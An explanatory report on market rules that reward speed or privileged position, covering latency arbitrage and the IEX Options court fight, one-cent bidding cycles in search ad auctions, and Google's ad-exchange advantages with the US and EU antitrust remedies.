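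US exchanges earn very little from trading itself. The average fee in 2015 was $0.0001 a share on each side, so a buyer of 1,000 shares paid 10 cents. Fees stay low because traders can send an order for any stock to any exchange, so the exchanges have to compete. But only Nasdaq can sell space for traders' computers next to its own servers, and that space gives no advantage in races on other exchanges. Each exchange therefore has a monopoly on fast access to its own market.

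Budish and colleagues estimate that the three largest exchange companies earned $675 million to $790 million from colocation and fast data in 2015, several times their income from trading fees. Assuming growth of 10 percent a year, they put the figure for 2022 at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion. Nasdaq's revenue from colocation and connections grew faster than that, by 16 percent a year from 2006 to 2017.

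In their model, an exchange that removed latency arbitrage by itself would win business from the others and could charge a higher trading fee. Once a second exchange copied it, competition would push the fee back to cost, and neither would have any revenue from speed. The following invented profits, in millions of dollars a year, show the problem for two exchanges:

| | Exchange B keeps continuous trading | Exchange B removes sniping |
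|---|---|---|
| Exchange A keeps continuous trading | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 0, B earns 15 |
| Exchange A removes sniping | A earns 15, B earns 0 | Both earn 0 |

If exchange A switches and exchange B copies it a year later, A earns $15 million over two years instead of $20 million, and nothing after that. Both exchanges are therefore better off leaving the market as it is. They face a prisoner's dilemma, but because they compete year after year, they can keep cooperating, which preserves the arms race among traders.

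A new exchange has no speed revenue to lose. With the same figures, it would gain from removing sniping if starting up cost less than the $15 million it could earn before others copied it. Budish and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage new exchanges to do this by lowering the cost of entry or temporarily banning copies. They think regulators would then not need to force all exchanges to change.

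IEX fits the description of a newcomer quite well, although it has grown more slowly than one might expect from the model. NYSE American, a small exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange's parent company, fits less well. It copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017, which in the model should have hurt IEX by competing away its advantage. But NYSE American attracted little trading with the delay and abandoned it in 2019.

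Regulation is another obstacle. US exchanges generally may not execute a trade at a worse price than a "protected" quote on another exchange, so brokers have a strong reason to send orders to the exchange with the best protected quote. This helps a newcomer such as IEX get orders. Under SEC staff guidance, a stock exchange could delay orders by less than a millisecond without losing this protection. IEX's delay is within that limit, but Cboe's proposed four-millisecond delay on EDGA was not, so Cboe planned to give up protected status for EDGA's quotes. The SEC still rejected the plan in February 2020, finding that Cboe had not shown that delaying only takers would avoid unfair discrimination.

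### The fight over IEX Options

In January 2025, IEX asked the SEC for permission to open an options exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay. Its software would compare quotes on eleven other options exchanges with the prices of the underlying shares. If an option's price looked about to change, the software would cancel or reprice the IEX quotes that the change would make stale. Only market makers could use this protection, and they could choose which quotes it covered.

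The SEC approved the exchange on 18 September 2025. Citadel Securities asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision. On 29 May 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected all five of Citadel's objections.

Citadel first argued that the SEC had no evidence of latency arbitrage in options. IEX had offered trading data in the earlier case about shares, but nothing similar this time. Rosenbaum replied that an exchange that hasn't opened can't produce data on its own trades. Five market makers had told the SEC in letters that sniping was common and costly, and nobody had submitted evidence that it was absent. Like Citadel, these firms had an interest in the outcome.

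The second objection was that the software would catch ordinary investors as well as snipers. IEX estimated that the software would affect quotes for less than 0.001 percent of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second, but for up to 0.2 percent, about 47 seconds, in certain options. Citadel argued that the share of orders affected mattered more than the share of time, because ordinary investors might also trade most when prices are moving.

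Rosenbaum accepted that this was possible but found no evidence for it. The SEC had also explained that counting orders could mislead, since a high count could mean the software was succeeding at stopping sniping orders. Citadel wanted the SEC to settle the question with the Consolidated Audit Trail, the database of US orders. The court held that the SEC didn't have to build a statistical model of such a large database within the 90 days it had to decide. The database could still have provided a better answer than either side's argument, so how often the rule affects ordinary investors remains an open question.

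Citadel's third objection was that IEX's quotes were not firm offers, since they could disappear while an order was in the coil, and so should not count as protected. But the plan that governs options trading lets each exchange's rules define when quotes are not firm. IEX's rules list four such situations, including a system malfunction, and repricing isn't one of them.

The fourth objection was unfair discrimination. IEX's software acts only when a price change would hurt the market maker. If the change would help the market maker, the old quote stays, and an incoming order can still trade at a price that is now bad for the taker. Citadel called this a "rigged game" that other traders would have to join, because brokers must send orders to the best quote.

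This is a serious objection, since the rule does treat the two sides differently. According to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026), the SEC acknowledged that some market makers would benefit directly while other traders would not. The court answered that the law bans only unfair discrimination. Market makers must quote continuously in many options, so they carry a risk that others don't, and the SEC expected that protecting them would lead to larger quotes and better prices for everyone. Other exchanges already let market makers cancel all their quotes on a company's options at once, which removes more liquidity than repricing a single option.

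The court also rejected the charge that a market maker using the software would be illegally "backing away," which means refusing to complete a trade after the exchange has matched the orders. An order in IEX's coil has not reached the matching engine, so it has not been matched.

Finally, Citadel said the rule would harm competition because other exchanges could not compete with it and it would "subsidize market makers that decline to modernize". Rosenbaum answered the first point by citing the SEC's estimate that IEX had about 3 percent of the stock market. IEX has grown since then, but its share is still too small to suggest that other exchanges can't compete.

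Citadel's complaint about subsidies was that slow market makers would survive when they would otherwise have had to invest in speed or leave. The SEC saw this as an advantage, because it expected more market makers to compete on price. Rosenbaum noted that the law protects competition, not any one competitor's position. Both sides therefore assumed that the exchange's rules affect which firms survive.

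A court reviewing an SEC decision asks only whether the agency considered the issues and reached a reasonable conclusion, so the ruling doesn't establish that the design works. Most of the benefits to investors were predictions.

IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options. It reprices quotes and also allocates trades in a way that weakens the reward for speed. IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* explains that customers' orders are filled first, and market makers at the same price then split the rest in proportion to the size of their quotes, apart from some portions reserved for designated firms. If two market makers offer 100 and 300 contracts and an order to buy 40 arrives, they sell 10 and 30, regardless of which quoted first.

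IEX planned to add options in six groups, the last on 30 October. The full list will therefore have traded for at most two months of 2026, too short a period for IEX's share of options trading that year to show whether slower market makers have returned to the business.

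## Changes to ad auction rules

Like financial exchanges, companies that run ad auctions have changed rules that rewarded a tactic or a privileged position. Search engines changed how they charge for clicks, Google stopped letting its own ad exchange bid last, and a US court has ordered Google to open its auctions to rivals.

### One-cent bidding wars in search

GoTo, a search company later renamed Overture, auctioned ad positions in its search results. The highest bidder's ad appeared first, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever someone clicked its ad. Advertisers could see rival bids and change their own at any time, so they didn't have to guess the lowest bid that would win.

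Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, explain why bids under this rule never settled. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B, and the minimum bid is $0.05. One cycle runs as follows:

| Move | A's bid | B's bid | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives up and drops to the minimum | $0.05 | $0.60 | B |
| B cuts its bid to a cent above A's | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |
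| A outbids B by a cent | $0.07 | $0.06 | A |
| B outbids A by a cent | $0.07 | $0.08 | B |
| They go on in one-cent steps until A reaches $0.59 | $0.59 | $0.58 | A |
| B outbids A by a cent | $0.59 | $0.60 | B |

A would now have to bid more than a click is worth to it, so it lowers its bid to $0.05 and the cycle restarts. A full cycle takes 56 moves. If the moves are evenly spaced, first place costs an average of $0.33 a click, and A holds it almost half the time even though B values it more.

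Overture's own autobidding tool made many of the bid changes. An advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the software raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the highest place within that limit. It also cut the bid whenever it could do so without losing a place. Edelman and Ostrovsky examined all bids for 1,000 top search terms from June 2002 to June 2003. For most terms, bids usually rose slowly and then fell suddenly, in a sawtooth pattern.

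The tool bid to win a position rather than to maximize profit, which could be expensive. Edelman and Ostrovsky use an estimate that an ad in second place gets about 78 clicks for every 100 in first place. A would therefore earn about $43 in second place at 5 cents a click, but only $10 in first place at 50 cents a click. A does better in second place once first place costs more than 17 cents a click, but the software would keep bidding for first place up to 60 cents.

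### Charging the next bid

Google later charged each advertiser roughly the bid of the advertiser one place below, as did Yahoo, which bought Overture in 2003. Under this rule, B can leave its bid at 80 cents because lowering it saves nothing. If A bids 17 cents, B pays 17 cents for first place and A pays the 5-cent minimum for second. A could take first place only by paying 80 cents a click, so neither has a reason to change its bid.

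The rule removed the reward for constantly lowering and raising bids. Success then depended more on having the most valuable use for a click and, at Google, on having an ad that people clicked on, because Google's ranking took click rates into account.

A more stable auction doesn't always earn the search engine more. In this example, the average price of first place falls from 33 cents to 17. With only one place for sale, A would have no cheap alternative and might bid its full 60 cents, in which case B would pay 60.

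Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges advertisers for the value of the clicks they take from others. Revenue would have been 34 percent lower for the average search term, but 7 percent higher for terms that averaged at least ten bidders. These revenue estimates are lower bounds, because Edelman and Ostrovsky treated an advertiser's highest bid in a week as the full value of a click to that advertiser.

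Bidders could still bid aggressively under the next-price rule. In 2007, Matthew Cary and colleagues studied "greedy" bidders, who repeatedly choose whichever place would earn them most given everyone else's last bids. A range of bids can win that place, so the bidder also needs a rule for choosing an exact bid. Under one such rule, bids settle at levels that produce the prices of a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, and prices can therefore be stable even when bidders are greedy.

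Yunhong Zhou and Rajan Lukose studied "vindictive" bidders, who raise their bids only to make a rival pay more. In second place, A pays 5 cents a click whatever it bids, so it can raise its bid from 17 cents to 59 without paying more. This raises B's price and cuts B's profit per 100 clicks from $63 to $21. Spite usually lowers a firm's own profit, but here A loses nothing, at least until B reacts. If B cuts its bid to 58 cents, A moves into first place and pays 58 cents a click, and its profit falls from $43 to $2.

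Quick reactions still seemed to matter in 2005. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ad for ten search terms about every seven minutes for almost two weeks. On both Google and Yahoo, the median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, two sites kept replacing each other in first place within minutes. Over three hours, one held the spot 58 percent of the time and the other 42 percent.

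One site took the top ad spot for "arthritis" on Google seven times in about two days, but each time it had lost the spot by the next check. Its rival held the spot for 98 percent of the period. Edelman and Ostrovsky suspect that the rival used a fast bidding program, while the other site used a slow one or had a person set its bids. They could not see the bids, though, and a technical cause might explain the changes.

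### Header bidding and the last look

In display advertising, some exchanges had the privilege of bidding before others. Publishers once offered each impression to one exchange at a time, starting with the exchange that had paid the most on average. If the first exchange met a $2 minimum, it won the impression, even if a bidder on the third exchange would have paid $6.

Google's exchange, AdX, had an advantage in this queue because Google also ran DFP, the ad server that most large publishers used. In a lawsuit, rival Index Exchange says that from 2010 a "first look" let AdX buy any impression before other exchanges could bid (PPC Land, *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*, 2026).

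Header bidding let publishers offer an impression to several exchanges at once instead of one after another. Code in the header of a web page requests the bids, then passes the best one to the ad server. But DFP used that bid as the minimum price for AdX, so AdX could still take the impression by paying slightly more, an advantage known as the "last look".

The earlier example of two bidders, each with a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shows the advantage of a last look. Suppose one bidder sees the other's bid and can beat it by a negligible amount. The other bidder, whose value is v, wins with a bid of b only if its rival's value is below b, so its expected profit is (v − b) × b. Its best bid is still v/2, and the bidder with the last look wins whenever its own value is higher than that bid.

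| Average per auction | Sealed bids | One bidder has a last look |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions won by the favoured bidder | 50% | 75% |
| Favoured bidder's profit | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| Other bidder's profit | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Publisher's revenue | 0.333 | 0.250 |

The favoured bidder wins 50% more auctions without being faster, richer or better at valuing impressions, and without having greater demand for them. Publishers would lose less in practice if several buyers on AdX competed and pushed the price above the minimum.

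### Why exchanges moved to first-price auctions

Header bidding also made second-price auctions a handicap for exchanges. Suppose one exchange receives bids of $8 and $2, and another receives $5 and $4. If both use second-price rules, they submit prices of $2.01 and $4.01 to the publisher, so the $5 bidder beats the $8 bidder. If the first exchange switches to first-price rules, it submits $8 and wins. An exchange that keeps the old rule while others switch will lose sales, even if it has the highest bidders. Competition therefore puts pressure on the auction rules, whatever the bidders' programs are trying to achieve.

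In 2019, Google switched to first-price auctions and ended the "last look," which had let AdX's buyers see the best header bid before bidding. This made it more important to be good at shading bids, which means bidding less than the ad slot is worth to the buyer. Many bidders took weeks or months to adjust.

In the same change, Google introduced "unified pricing rules", which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. A publisher that wanted to rely less on Google could no longer, for example, set a minimum of $3 for AdX and $2 for other exchanges. According to PPC Land, Google presented the rules as a simplification.

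It is unclear how much business the switch moved between exchanges. The European Commission puts AdX's share of the ad exchange market at 60 to 70 percent, but a single range can't show whether that share changed after 2019. In Xandr's records, some bidders gained and others lost when its publishers switched, but the records cover only one exchange.

AdX had another advantage that didn't depend on the last look. Google Ads, Google's buying tool for smaller advertisers, sent most of its bids there. Teads, an advertising company that sued Google in August 2026, alleges that about 90 percent of Google Ads demand goes only through AdX. It estimates that if Google Ads had bid on rival exchanges as its competitors do, those exchanges would have sold 6.88 trillion more impressions between 2017 and 2023, an increase of more than a third. Teads is seeking damages, but if its estimate is even roughly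 right, access to Google's advertisers affected exchanges' shares far more than small differences in bidding skill could have.

### The US case against Google

On 17 April 2025, Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges in open-web display advertising. She rejected a third claim, about ad networks for advertisers. Google had 91 percent of the ad server market.

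Brinkema found that Google had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP, because a publisher needed DFP to receive AdX's bids in real time. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists the first look, the last look and unified pricing rules among the policies that strengthened the monopoly. An algorithm bidding through a rival exchange could therefore lose auctions because of rules that changing its code could not overcome.

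The US government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winner in DFP, and sell the rest of DFP later if competition did not return. On 2 September 2026, she refused all three requests and instead ordered Google to change its conduct. The table combines accounts by PPC Land, Montoya and the Department of Justice (2026).

| Practice | Google's advantage | What the order requires |
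|---|---|---|
| First look | AdX could buy before rivals bid | Google may not use it for open-web display ads |
| Last look | AdX could bid after seeing the best rival price | Google may not use it for open-web display ads |
| Unified pricing rules | Publishers could not ask AdX for a higher minimum | Google must drop the rules and let publishers set a minimum for each bidder |
| Real-time AdX bids for DFP only | Publishers using other ad servers lost access to Google's buyers | AdX must bid through other ad servers and connect to Prebid, an open-source header bidding system |
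| Google Ads favouring AdX | Rival exchanges received few of its bids | Google Ads may favour AdX only where advertisers' return targets call for it |

If the order works, an exchange's success will depend less on sharing an owner with the ad server and more on its fees and the buyers it attracts. Google will still have the advantages of its scale and data.

Brinkema's reasons for refusing a breakup were mostly practical. According to PPC Land, she saw no obvious buyer for AdX, worried about small publishers that use DFP for free, and expected appeals to delay a sale for years. Courts can begin enforcing changes in conduct within a year. Montoya adds that Brinkema thought AI might disrupt open-web display advertising.

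The government's best counterargument was that whenever Google dropped one way of favouring itself, it found another. The 2019 switch fits this description, because Google gave up the last look and simultaneously took away publishers' power to charge AdX more. Brinkema replied that a breakup is not meant to guarantee that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again.

The general ban on favouring AdX should cover more new tactics than the bans on named practices. But bids can differ for legitimate reasons, so the court's monitor will have to distinguish favouritism from ordinary bid shading. Montoya reports that Brinkema exempted DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, from the data-sharing and interoperability requirements. Index Exchange says Google used DV360 to run Project Poirot, its programme for lowering bids on rival exchanges. Montoya also reports that the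 order lasts six years instead of the fifteen the government wanted.

Brinkema gave the two sides 30 days from the September order to submit a joint final judgment, according to PPC Land's *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* (2026). The Department of Justice welcomed the order but said it was still considering its options. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* interprets this as leaving open an appeal of the refusal to order a breakup. Google told the court it would need 12 to 18 months to make the changes it had proposed, so exchanges' market shares at the end of 2026 can't yet show whether the order works.

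### The European case

The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September 2025 for abusing its dominant position from 2014 to 2025. Its decision covers much of the same conduct, including the first look, the last look, unified pricing rules and Project Poirot.

Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) reports that the Commission suggested a breakup might be necessary but first asked Google to propose a solution. In November 2025, Google offered changes in conduct similar to those Brinkema later ordered. The competition lawyer Damien Geradin called them "entirely useless". In January 2026, Google asked the EU's courts to annul the decision.

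Euractiv describes the US ruling as a new obstacle to a European breakup of Google. In *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, Kirkwood (2026) still treated the question as open in mid-September and asked whether an EU-only breakup would be technically and legally feasible.
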